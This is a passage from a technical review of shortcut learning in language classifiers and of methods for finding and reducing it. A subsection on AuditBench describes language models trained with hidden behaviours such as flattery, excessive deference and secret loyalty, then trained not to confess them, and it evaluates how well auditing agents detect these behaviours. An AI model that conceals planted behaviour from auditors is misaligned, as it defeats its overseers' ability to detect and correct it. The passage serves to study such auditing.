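The effect on a second shortcut depends on whether the first model used it. Suppose hypothesis length gives the right label 80% of the time, independently of overlap, and the first model ignored it. Length points to the wrong label in about 20% of the first model's errors, the same share as in the rest of the data, so repeating those examples in training leaves length's log-odds weight at 1.39. If the first model relied on both cues, its errors would include many counterexamples to each, and the second round of training could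 reduce reliance on both.

The table shows accuracy on two text datasets. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. Group DRO, unlike the other two methods, had group labels for the training data.

| | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
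| **Standard training** | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| **Group DRO** | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

On MultiNLI, the method closed about half the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. The worst group was neutral pairs with a negation. The error set was much less selective than the invented example's: it contained 67% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of the set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. On CivilComments, the method nearly matched group DRO, but Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well.

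### Learning from a weak partner

Ravichander's group used the product of experts with a teacher that relied on a known cue, but the method also works with a weak model that is not given the cue. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a 4-million-parameter version of BERT as the weak model and the usual 110-million-parameter version as the main one. They trained the small model on MNLI and froze it, then trained the large one so that the two models' combined probabilities gave the right label. They tested the large model alone.

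Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 95% for both the judge pair, where it is the right label, and the doctor pair, where it is wrong. While the main model still gives each label the same probability, the combined model gives the right label a probability of 95% on the judge pair and 5% on the doctor pair. The doctor pair therefore contributes 19 times as much to the gradient. To correct the combined answer, the main model must give "not entailment" a very high probability on the doctor pair.

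| | Ordinary MNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak model alone** | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| **Standard BERT** | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| **Product of experts** | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| **Product of experts plus standard loss** | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The method greatly reduced errors on the misleading half of HANS but increased them on the other half. Adding the standard loss recovered most of what the method had lost on ordinary data but removed about half the gain. On a question-answering test with distracting sentences added to the passages, the gain was small. The F1 score rose from 54.0 to 54.9, while the score on ordinary questions fell from 88.7 to 83.1. With the standard loss added, the two scores were 56.8 and 86.5.

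In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) created a weak model by training a full-sized BERT for three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples. They used its predictions in the three methods that Ravichander's group later tested, and compared the results with published versions of those methods that used a named cue. PAWS is a challenge set for recognising paraphrases, in which sentences can share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. FEVER-Symmetric tests fact-checking with cues in the claim balanced out.

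| Method and source of information | HANS, accuracy | PAWS, F1 on non-paraphrases | FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard BERT** | 61.5% | 17.6 | 63.1% |
| **Reweighting, named cue** | 69.2% | 51.2 | 66.5% |
| **Reweighting, weak model** | 68.6% | 69.9 | 65.6% |
| **Product of experts, named cue** | 67.9% | 61.2 | 66.2% |
| **Product of experts, weak model** | 68.5% | 69.4 | 65.3% |
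| **Confidence regularisation, named cue** | 69.1% | 30.9 | 66.2% |
| **Confidence regularisation, weak model** | 67.7% | 33.1 | 66.1% |

Using the weak model worked about as well as naming the cue on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, and better on the non-paraphrases in PAWS. But reweighting with the weak model lowered the score on PAWS paraphrases from 48.7 to 43.7. These results are from 2020 and one small model, but they are strong evidence that a method can reduce reliance on a shortcut without being told what it is.

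Later work changed where the weak predictions come from. For example, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, derived them from the main model's own early layers and trained both parts together.

### Negation gets worse

A weak model trained on MNLI should pick up both word overlap and negation. Sanh and colleagues checked this by sorting 1,000 training examples that their weak model got wrong with high confidence. In 43%, it wrongly answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43%, it wrongly answered "entailment" when the sentences shared at least five words. They also noticed that negative words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a wrong answer of "contradiction", a cue they had not been looking for.

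We would therefore expect weak-model training to help with both cues. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) tested this on HANS and on entailed MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. It used two kinds of weak model, one small and one trained on 2,000 examples. It also tested removing selected weights from a trained BERT instead of retraining it.

| | HANS | Entailed pairs with negation |
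|---|---|---|
| **Standard BERT** | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| **Retrained, weak model with little data** | 67.1% | 74.8% |
| **Retrained, small weak model** | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| **Weights removed, weak model with little data** | 68.7% | 75.6% |
| **Weights removed, small weak model** | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| **Weights removed, hypothesis-only model** | 64.3% | 79.0% |

All four versions that used a weak model improved on HANS but did worse on negation. The only version that avoided this drop used a hypothesis-only model instead, which targets cues like negation, and it barely improved on standard BERT.

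Under the additive rule, the loss may occur because word overlap often supports the right answer on these pairs, and training that weakens overlap more than negation removes some of that support. Meissner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and part of the loss could reflect the drop of one to three points in overall MNLI accuracy. Either way, the result shows that a method designed to be general can still weaken one shortcut more than another.

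### When the shortcut is not the easy part

Weak-model methods rely on simplicity bias, so they should work best when the shortcut is much easier to learn than the task. Utama and colleagues demonstrated such a case by adding a number code that usually revealed the label to 30% of MNLI examples. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right code and almost 0% on pairs with the wrong one. But a one-digit code is about as easy to learn as a cue can be. The imitation of an author's style in the Yelp experiments is harder to learn, and a weak model might miss it. Counterexamples to that cue would then be no more common among the model's errors than in the rest of the data.

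A weak model also learns some of the task itself. When Sanh and colleagues increased the weak model's size to 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the misleading half of HANS, but only 3% on the other half and 28% on ordinary MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. A developer would notice such a large drop on ordinary data but could miss a smaller one.

The opposite error occurs when the easier feature is the core one, a possibility the labels cannot rule out. A method that relied on an initial, biased model made this error on the coloured digits when colour was the core feature.

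Methods that rely on a model's errors also have little to learn from if the model fits its training data almost perfectly, as Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity*. This is why *Just Train Twice* stops training its first model early. On photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not. Le and colleagues avoid the need for errors by grouping examples according to the trained model's internal representations, then extracting a smaller network that relies less on those groups. They tested this only on images.

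### Choosing the settings

Every weak-model method has settings, such as when to stop training the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors. Developers usually pick the settings that work best on a *validation set*, examples held out of training. For the results above, Liu and colleagues picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set. They then repeated the selection using average accuracy, which can be measured without them.

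The table shows worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs and on recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs. Learning from Failure trains a biased model and a main model side by side. CVaR DRO repeatedly gives weight to the examples with the highest current loss.

| Method | Birds, chosen by worst group | Birds, chosen by average | Hair, chosen by worst group | Hair, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
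| **Just Train Twice** | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| **Learning from Failure** | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| **CVaR DRO** | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

*Just Train Twice* lost 24 points on birds and 40 on hair colour. Without group labels for selection, all three methods did worse than standard training, which scored 72.6% on birds and 47.2% on hair colour. However, standard training had an advantage because its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. The comparison covers only images, so the size of the loss on text is uncertain.

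The amount of labelling can be small, as *Just Train Twice* still reached 86.9% on birds with 119 labelled validation examples. But someone has to know which groups to label, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be especially difficult in real applications. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, reduced the settings to one, the share of data used to train the final layer, and reported good results on images and text. This simplifies selection, but the version without group labels for training still had them in the validation set.

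Utama and colleagues found a way to choose settings for text tasks without group labels or challenge sets. They used the experiment with number codes to derive a rule: the weak model should correctly classify 60% to 70% of the training examples it has not seen, and be more than 90% confident in over 90% of its predictions. This is the best evidence against the claim that these methods always need labelled validation data. The rule worked on three tasks, but it assumes that natural shortcuts resemble the planted code.

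In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tried to replace group labels with inferred environments. Their method, EVaLS, starts with a normally trained model and retrains only its final layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. An algorithm splits separate validation data into environments in which the model's predictions relate differently to the class labels, and EVaLS chooses the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

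On three image datasets, EVaLS raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.4%, from 47.4% to 85.3%, and from 18.7% to 82.1%. Choosing settings with true group labels gave similar results (89.4%, 84.6% and 83.5%), so developers working with images can sometimes choose settings without those labels.

The method did not extend to the two text datasets, which Ghaznavi and colleagues treat as outside its scope. In the image datasets, the share of minority examples in a class differed between the inferred environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. For two of MultiNLI's three classes, the difference was only 1.1 and 1.9 points, so the split contained almost no information about negation. When Ghaznavi and colleagues used true group labels to choose settings, the same retraining method reached 75.1% on MultiNLI's worst group, compared with 64.8% for standard training. The retraining therefore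 worked on text, but the method lacked a way to select settings without those labels.

Another method compares two datasets. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to find an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but is related to the label differently in a second dataset. The second dataset needs no labels but, as with environments, its mix of groups must differ from that of the training data.

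### What remains inside the model

A model can do better on a challenge set and still encode the information behind the shortcut. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect cues from BERT's internal representation, such as whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. They measured how easily a probe could extract a cue with a compression score based on minimum description length, where a higher score means easier extraction.

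For word overlap on MNLI, the score was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after standard training, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after various kinds of debiasing. With the same debiasing methods, accuracy on the misleading overlap cases in HANS rose from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%. Strengthening one debiasing method also made the cue easier to extract.

More robust models usually had more accessible cues. The correlation between robustness and accessibility was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue and negative for negation on MNLI, but each correlation covers only six to eight models. On SNLI, two methods made overlap less accessible and still improved results on HANS, so debiasing does not require cues to become more accessible.

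Information about a shortcut in a model's representation is not necessarily harmful. Mendelson and Belinkov note that information about negation may help a model generalise. A probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer. Still, the finding means that a good HANS score does not prove that training has removed information about overlap from the representation, and later training might make the model rely on overlap again.

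If a model's representation already contains both the cue and the core feature, retraining only the final layer may be enough to reduce reliance on the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a model normally, freezing everything except the final layer, and retraining that layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Ghaznavi and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy as 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with 64.8% and 61.2% for standard training. These results are close to those of group DRO, which trains the whole network.

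These results support the view that models often learn useful core features in standard training but rely on them too little. They also make Mendelson and Belinkov's finding less important, because a model can become more robust while the shortcut remains in its representation. But a final layer can't use a core feature that the representation lacks, and balancing the retraining data by group is possible only if someone has already identified the shortcut.

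### Mixing representations

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, aimed to change the representation as well. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small model and treats the examples it gets wrong as the minority. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example *x*ᵢ, the method adds part of the representation of a random minority example *x*ⱼ with the same label:

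$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j)$$

Here *f* produces the representation and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, the method might mix features from an entailed pair with little word overlap into the representation of an entailed pair with complete overlap. The label stays the same, but overlap predicts it less reliably.

The table compares methods on BERT. The out-of-distribution and stress tests are separate collections of difficult examples for MNLI. The last column is the average over six tasks in GLUE-X, a benchmark that tests models on datasets other than those they trained on.

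| | Ordinary MNLI | Out of distribution | Stress tests | GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 69.3 |
| **Weak-model product of experts** | 83.8% | 71.8% | 62.3% | 69.5 |
| **InterpoLL** | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% | 72.4 |

Sanh and colleagues' method helped on the first difficult test but hardly changed the other results. InterpoLL improved on both difficult tests and on GLUE-X, with almost no loss on ordinary data. It also raised HANS accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5% for a T5 language model with 3 billion parameters, so the gains were not limited to small models. Like the older methods, InterpoLL depends on a weak model to find the minority examples.

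### How unknown the shortcuts were

None of these methods needs a description of the shortcut during training, but they differ in how much information they need to choose their settings. *Just Train Twice* needs group labels for this, so its published results show how well it works when somebody already knows the groups. Korakakis and colleagues therefore list it among the methods that require prior information. The method of Utama and colleagues needs neither such labels nor challenge sets to choose its settings, so there is more reason to expect it to work on unknown shortcuts.

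Even then, the main tests covered word overlap and negation, which researchers had identified before they designed these methods. Both cues fit the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn. Success on HANS shows that a method can find word overlap without being told about it, but it is little evidence that the method can find cues that are harder to learn or that nobody has built a test for. For example, Rajaee's group found that weak-model training left errors at low overlap largely unchanged.

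Tests on other datasets are less tied to known cues. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation with a weak model raised accuracy on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. The version that targeted word overlap gained 0.4 points on average but lost accuracy on two datasets. This supports the idea that a broad method has fewer side effects than one aimed at a single cue. But the gains are small, and because the datasets also differ in subject and style, we can't tell from these results which cues the model stopped using.

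Ghaznavi and colleagues ran a more direct test on images, with one shortcut hidden from the people choosing the settings. The model had to recognise the object in the top half of a picture. The type of image in the bottom half and its colour were both shortcuts, but only the first had group labels. When colour matched the class label 95% of the time in training, last-layer retraining with the available group labels scored about 35 points lower on the worst group than the same method with group labels for both shortcuts. EVaLS, which used no group labels, did better than the version with labels for one shortcut. The labels for the known shortcut had directed the retraining towards that shortcut and away from the hidden one.

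## Blind tests of whether unknown shortcuts can be found

Developers can train against a shortcut once they find it, so a reliable way to find shortcuts would remove much of the difficulty with unknown ones. Many published discoveries are weak evidence that a method can do this, because the researchers already knew which shortcut to expect. In a blind test, someone plants a shortcut, and a person or program looks for it without being told what it is.

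A search can also find only the kinds of shortcuts it can express. A method that highlights words can flag "not", but it can't show that a model compares the lengths of two sentences. If a search finds nothing, the model may still use a shortcut that the search couldn't express.

### Explanations for people who suspect nothing

Developers often use explanation methods to check what a trained model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds on image classifiers:

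- **Feature attribution** highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the answer.
- **Concept activation** measures how much an answer depends on each concept in a list that the user supplies.
- **Training-point ranking** finds the training examples that most influenced an answer.

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as relying on this signal if adding it to other pictures changed the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

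Feature attribution usually highlighted the tag when the picture contained one, even for models that ignored it, so a developer could not have told from the highlight whether a model relied on the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the highlights matched the tag's location with scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for dog classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that did not.

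A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the highlights of tag-reliant and normal models on such pictures, and concluded that the highlights gave no warning of the shortcut. The scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because the highlights did differ for three of the four attribution methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a difference would not reveal its cause.

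Concept activation shows the vocabulary problem most directly. It detected the tag and the stripes when they were on its concept list. When they were left off, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between normal and tag-reliant models. It had trouble with the blurred background even when that was on the list.

The blind part of the study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

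| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature attribution** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Concept activation** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Training-point ranking** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **None** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. Feature attribution and concept activation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rated it below the middle of the scale.

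*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective after all, and proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown. Both papers evaluate explanations using signals that researchers planted, so neither shows how often explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody planted.

### Scores for individual words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on text. They trained BERT and an LSTM on film reviews and online comments, to which they added examples containing made-up tokens. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another a negative one. In the second, these tokens predicted the label only if a third token was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label.

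Both models learned the shortcuts almost perfectly. On test texts where only the planted tokens could predict the label, they were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained without the tokens. An explanation method should therefore rank the planted tokens above all other words.

One simple method scores each word by the length of a gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in the word's embedding. For BERT, planted tokens made up at least 99% of the method's top-ranked words in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and never less than 87%. For the LSTM, they made up only about 50% in six of the nine.

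Averaging the numbers in the same gradient vector, instead of taking its length, reduced BERT's figures to between 34% and 46%. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, also often did poorly on BERT. A developer who used either method would probably have missed a shortcut that the vector's length revealed. The best method depended on the model, and choosing it required knowing the planted tokens.

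These results are encouraging for shortcuts made of words, but the test was easier than a real search in two ways. Every test text contained the shortcut, and a program checked the rankings against the planted tokens. In a real search, a person would see familiar words highlighted and have to judge which ones should not matter. Bastings and colleagues left out word overlap and grammatical cues because these methods score individual words. Even if a method highlighted every shared word in the doctor and actor pair, the highlights would look much the same whether the model relied on the overlap or tracked who paid whom.

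### Patterns written as programs

Some methods described as automatic still need someone to list the candidate attributes first. For example, *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) estimates the causal effect of each attribute of a text on the label, then trains the classifier to give the attribute the same influence. This avoids a strict division into core and spurious attributes. In a simplified linear model, the estimates only have to rank the attributes correctly. But the training data must include a value for every candidate attribute, so the method can't find a shortcut that nobody thought to record.

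Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to write the list. On MNLI, their procedure has five steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Check the code.** The procedure merges duplicates, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description. This left 172 patterns.
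3. **Filter by statistics.** A statistical test looks for links between patterns and labels in 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
4. **Edit the examples.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as exploited.
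5. **Build groups.** The same code sorts the training examples by whether they contain each exploited pattern. Methods that need group labels can then use these groups.

The statistical filter has to allow for the large number of candidates. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 possible links, and about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance even if none were real. Ravuru and Srivastava correct for this. A larger vocabulary adds more hypotheses, which makes weak but real links harder to distinguish from chance.

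The paper's introduction gives the word "never" as an example, with an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. In the detailed results, this figure is for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never", "not" and "don't". About 53% of the pairs with one of these words in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28% of other pairs. The odds of contradiction are therefore about 1.13 to 1 with a negation word and 0.40 to 1 without one, and their ratio matches the reported figure, apart from rounding.

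This describes the dataset but doesn't show whether a classifier uses the words, which the editing step tests. Removing the negation from the hypothesis without changing the label lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.9 points on average.

### What the edits confirmed

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs of each model. Although the two models had learned from the same dataset, three of the patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

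Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a model need not use a strong correlation, citing the only pattern that failed on both models. This pattern, an absolute word such as "every" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis, had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost the same as for negation, but only 27 distinct pairs were available to test it, compared with 421 for negation. The test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

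The confirmed patterns are also less clearly "causal" than the paper suggests. An edit that removes word overlap changes much of the sentence, and the procedure compares the resulting drop with zero, not with the drop from an irrelevant rewrite as Alavi's PEEL does. However, rewriting alone does not always have an effect, since some edits barely changed RoBERTa's predictions.

When several patterns occur together, the edits usually remove all of them at once. This helps detect redundant shortcuts, which tests that change one cue at a time can miss, but it can't show how much each pattern contributes.

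In the audit of accepted rewrites, a person judged that 45 of 50 MNLI rewrites had kept the right answer. The other five were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". That error rate is low for measuring a model, though Alavi's results suggest that even 5% wrong edits can harm a model trained on them.

### Mostly familiar shortcuts

The ten patterns amount to fewer than ten discoveries. Three are versions of word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words, and one is a hypothesis much longer than its premise. Wu and colleagues had already included overlap, relative length and individual words in their filter. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts these models use, so MNLI is a good test of whether the procedure recovers known shortcuts.

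The test was not blind, however. The prompt says that a pattern may measure word overlap or length ratios, for example, which reveals two of the three kinds. GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of MNLI's flaws, since researchers had discussed them in many papers. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed nine of the same ten patterns, but it was given the same task and could have been trained on the same papers.

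A better test would use a dataset with a newly planted shortcut and a prompt that didn't mention the shortcut's type, especially since Alavi's similar procedure never proposed word overlap on MNLI.

The results on toxic comments are somewhat stronger evidence of discovery. The dataset's creators had marked comments that mention any of eight identities, but the procedure did not use these annotations. Six of its ten patterns contained identity words, and together they covered every identity except "male" and "female". A simpler search for the individual words most strongly linked to toxicity found only insults.

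The procedure also selected insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious pattern, and removing them had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. But calling someone an idiot is often what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to judge how much these words should affect the prediction, as with negation in NLI.

### Training with the discovered patterns

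Ravuru and Srivastava tried several training methods with the patterns they had found. The best method for HANS was a version of product of experts with extra weights to balance the groups. Its teacher received only information about whether each pattern was present. The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI by at most 1.2 points.

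| HANS pairs | BERT, standard | BERT, treated | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap misleads** | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| **Subsequence misleads** | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| **Constituent misleads** | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |
| **All of HANS** | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |

BERT still did much worse than guessing on two of the three kinds of misleading pair. Its result on the first varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

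It is also unclear how much the discovery step contributes. With an ordinary product of experts, the discovered patterns raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 63.8%. A list of ten individual words, which can't express overlap, raised it to 60.5%. The word list therefore achieved about 8 of the 11 points gained with the discovered patterns, although its result comes from a single training run. As in the experiments by Rajaee's group, a model can improve on HANS without any training step aimed at overlap.

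On toxic comments, retraining only the last layer worked better. With the discovered groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. The published result for BERT with manually labelled groups is 70.1%. Here the discovered groups could replace manual labels for training, even though they missed two identities.

The training method mattered as much as the list. With product of experts, the discovered patterns gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, below the 69.3% from the insults-only word list. Compared with the average of three simpler discovery methods, the model was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for every identity. Khani and Liang had found a similar trade-off when they removed identity terms.

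### No shortcuts found in film reviews

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The ten patterns selected for each set were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them as shortcuts. Removing these words while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. These averages come from a single training run.

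They consider this the correct result, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. A test that rejects such words is useful, since training a model to ignore them could harm it. But the result does not support the claim in the paper's appendix that BERT ignores sentiment words, because the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words, which BERT could have used instead.

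It also doesn't show that the model has no shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review that contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". None of the ten IMDB patterns checks for a rating. The vocabulary was large enough to include such a check, which takes only a line of code, so either GPT-4o did not propose it or the later steps did not select it.

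Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that simple tests of the input can't express shortcuts based on topic, style or other properties that depend on meaning. The imitation of an author's style in the Yelp experiments is one such shortcut. None of 95 candidates survived on part of another dataset, and Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that part had no surface cues or only cues that their code couldn't express.

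### Searching inside the model

A model's internal representations might reveal cues that nobody thought to describe. Probes, the simple classifiers that Mendelson and Belinkov used, can't find such cues on their own because they need examples labelled for a particular cue.

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) uses two probes in each layer, one for the task label and one for a known shortcut. Each probe finds a direction in the representation, and the paper measures how closely the two directions align. In one experiment, the shortcut was letter case, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews followed this pattern, a small Llama model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and the two directions became more aligned.

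Low alignment did not reliably indicate safety, though. When the cue was a label such as "Speaker 1" at the start of a review, alignment stayed low, but Llama's accuracy was about 30 points lower without the cue. The gap for word overlap was only about 15 points. Singh's measure can help diagnose a shortcut that somebody has named, but it is not a method for finding unknown ones.

*Sparse autoencoders* can be used to search for shortcuts without naming a cue first. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at each position in a text as a combination of a few features from a long list. People or language models can then label each feature by examining the text that activates it. Because the list is learned from the activations, it could include something nobody suspected. But searchers can find a shortcut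 only if it corresponds to recognisable features and is active on the texts they examine.

### Audits of models with a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of finding planted behaviour in language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. These behaviours are broader than classification shortcuts, but here too the auditor must find an unwanted rule without being told what it is.

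Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them adversarially on questions that had made them confess. The models confessed much less often, but they still showed the behaviour more than ordinary Llama did. Because the training targeted confession, which was one sign of the behaviour, it mainly made the behaviour harder to find.

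The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation counted as successful if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table shows the share of successful investigations for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
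| **None** | 35.5% |
| **Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts** | 58.0% |
| **Writing the user's next message, with a helper model** | 53.2% |
| **Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model** | 51.6% |
| **Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent** | 30.9% |
| **Changing activations to make the model more honest** | 22.3% |

The first two tools with a helper extend techniques from auditing work by Marks and colleagues (2025). Without a helper to write many varied prompts, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the number and variety of prompts seem to have mattered more than the technique.

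Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The agent received features from 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular situations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders this way in an audit, but a person with more relevant texts might do better.

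Success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Investigations using the best tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time when the model had learned it from documents, but the tool helped much less when the model had learned it from conversations. Models usually learn natural shortcuts from examples, as they did in the conversations, so those results are probably the better guide to how well the tool would find natural shortcuts.

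The situations explored limited the search, as did the words available to describe a behaviour. The summaries in the table came from an auditing agent called Petri, whose standard instructions focus on sabotage and similar scenarios. With these summaries, the auditor identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without them, but it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

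Even these audits were only partly blind, since the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a slightly stricter set-up, in which the auditor knows that a model has at most one planted behaviour and can answer that it has none. The auditor works only from the model's answers to a set of questions, and is warned that many behaviours can't appear in such answers.

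A developer looking for natural shortcuts doesn't know how many there are, and nobody can tell them which guesses are right. They have to test each guess separately, for example by editing the text to remove the suspected cue without changing the correct answer. Such edits are practical for negation or an identity term, but much harder for a cue such as style, which runs through the whole text.

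## Observations of large language models, reward models and agents

Most of the text experiments so far used BERT or similar models trained on one task with one dataset. Today's systems are much larger and are trained on far more varied text. Developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Any of these changes could reduce reliance on shortcuts, but reinforcement learning can also create new ones if the score depends on surface features.

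Testing a finished model reveals less about causes than planting a cue in its training data does. Outsiders usually can't see what the model was trained on, so they can show that an irrelevant change affects its answers, but they have to infer where it learned to respond to that change. They also can't test for cues that nobody has thought of.

### Old tests, larger models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on their Shortcut Suite, which combines the three parts of HANS with three altered versions of 3,000 MNLI pairs. The first alteration adds a true but irrelevant negation to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red". The second inserts phrases like "and red is red" five times, and the third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with and without an instruction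 to reason step by step.

| Test | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, no examples, step by step | Llama 2 70B, three examples | Llama 2 70B, three examples, step by step |
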